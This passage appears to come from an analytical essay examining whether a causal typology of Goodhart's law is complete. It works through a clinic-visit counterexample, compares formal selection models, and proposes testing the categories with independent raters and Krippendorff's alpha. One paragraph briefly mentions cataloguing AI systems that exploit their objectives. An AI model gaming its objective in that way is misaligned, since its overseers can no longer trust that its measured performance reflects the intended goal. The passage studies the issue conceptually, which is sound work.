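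The fit is strained in several places, including the case of regulators who, like the windmill planner, need not be mistaken about anything. The post also concedes that, strictly speaking, intervening on the variables in a causal diagram can't change the diagram. If an action seems to break it, the diagram was incomplete. Tampering and performative feedback would then be learning failures, along with proxies that never tracked the goal. That removes the distinction the 2018 definition depends on, between a proxy that optimization broke and one that was bad from the start.

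The typology also fits selection poorly. Mateusz treats the noise in a regressional effect as a direct link from the intervention to the measurement, because random components in the diagram have no causes. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the noise is a random component. For example, a scout who picks tall players selects for luck in the relation between height and ability without influencing that luck.

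The typology has no category for a goal that changes, because its diagram leaves out the optimizer's preferences. It also cannot represent three language models that beat each other in a circle, because it requires every set of options to contain a best one.

Structure, function and randomness cover everything in such a diagram, so the typology is complete in the sense that every mistake about the diagram falls under at least one of them. But some of these mistakes have nothing to do with optimization. One of Mateusz's examples is the old belief that planets move in circles at constant speed. People held this mistaken belief without trying to influence how planets move.

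### What would settle the questions

One case that meets the 2018 definition but fits none of the four categories would show that the list is incomplete. Nobody appears to have published one as of late 2026. The most promising candidates may involve well-meaning third parties, since the adversarial category requires an agent with different goals.

Suppose a health ministry sends nurses to the villages with the most clinic visits, because visits have tracked illness. A charity that also wants healthier villages runs free buses to some of the clinics. Visits there double, and the nurses go to the wrong villages. The charity is not the regulator, and it seems to share the ministry's goal. However, each way of filling in the story removes the gap:

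- If the charity only wanted to help people reach a doctor, the ministry's use of the visit count did not break the relationship, so this is not a Goodhart effect.
- If it wanted to attract nurses to its own villages, its goal differed from the ministry's, and the effect is adversarial.
- If it tried to raise the count because it took visits as a sign of good care, it was acting as a regulator itself, and the effect is causal.

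A real counterexample would have to rule out all three.

A proof that some set of categories is exhaustive would settle the disagreement the other way, but nobody appears to have published one either. Such a proof is easy if the categories are broad enough, so a useful one would have to derive them from precise definitions of optimization and collapse. It would also have to allow for changes in the channel, the population and the goal, or show that keeping them fixed excludes no failures.

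Majka and El-Mhamdi's work is probably the closest, but they keep the goal and the metric fixed, consider only selection, and leave adversaries and the combination of metrics for later. Their four outcomes also overlap. With normally distributed variables, the correlation approaches zero but stays above it, so this case meets the formal conditions for both "no Goodhart" and "benign". The four conditions also don't cover a case where the expected goal keeps rising and falling as the cutoff rises, coming ever closer to its maximum each time. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question in formalizing the law, but a model of selection alone can't answer it.

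Whether four stated categories cover a stated definition has an answer, even if other definitions and categories would be just as legitimate. One could object that there is no correct list to complete. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate catalogue of failures for each AI system from records of its behaviour, and denies that a hidden "ground-truth taxonomy" exists. That may be right about catalogues of this kind, but the objection doesn't apply to checking stated categories against a stated definition.

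It is easier to test whether the categories are usable, by asking independent raters to sort the same examples. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes sorting many examples of AI systems that exploit their objectives, along with human cases of perverse incentives. Nobody appears to have published a test with independent raters.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) provides a possible design from another field. Seven language models classified the same 186 research claims using identical instructions and calibration examples. The researchers required in advance that agreement exceed 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

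A correction for chance would matter here because the adversarial category is so broad. Suppose two raters each label 80% of the examples adversarial and divide the rest equally among the other three categories. They would agree on about 65% of the examples by chance, so if they actually agreed on 80%, alpha would be only about 0.42. Raters would also need a "none of these" option, since without it even perfect agreement couldn't reveal a missing category. If the raters were language models trained on similar text, they might agree because they had learned the same mistakes.
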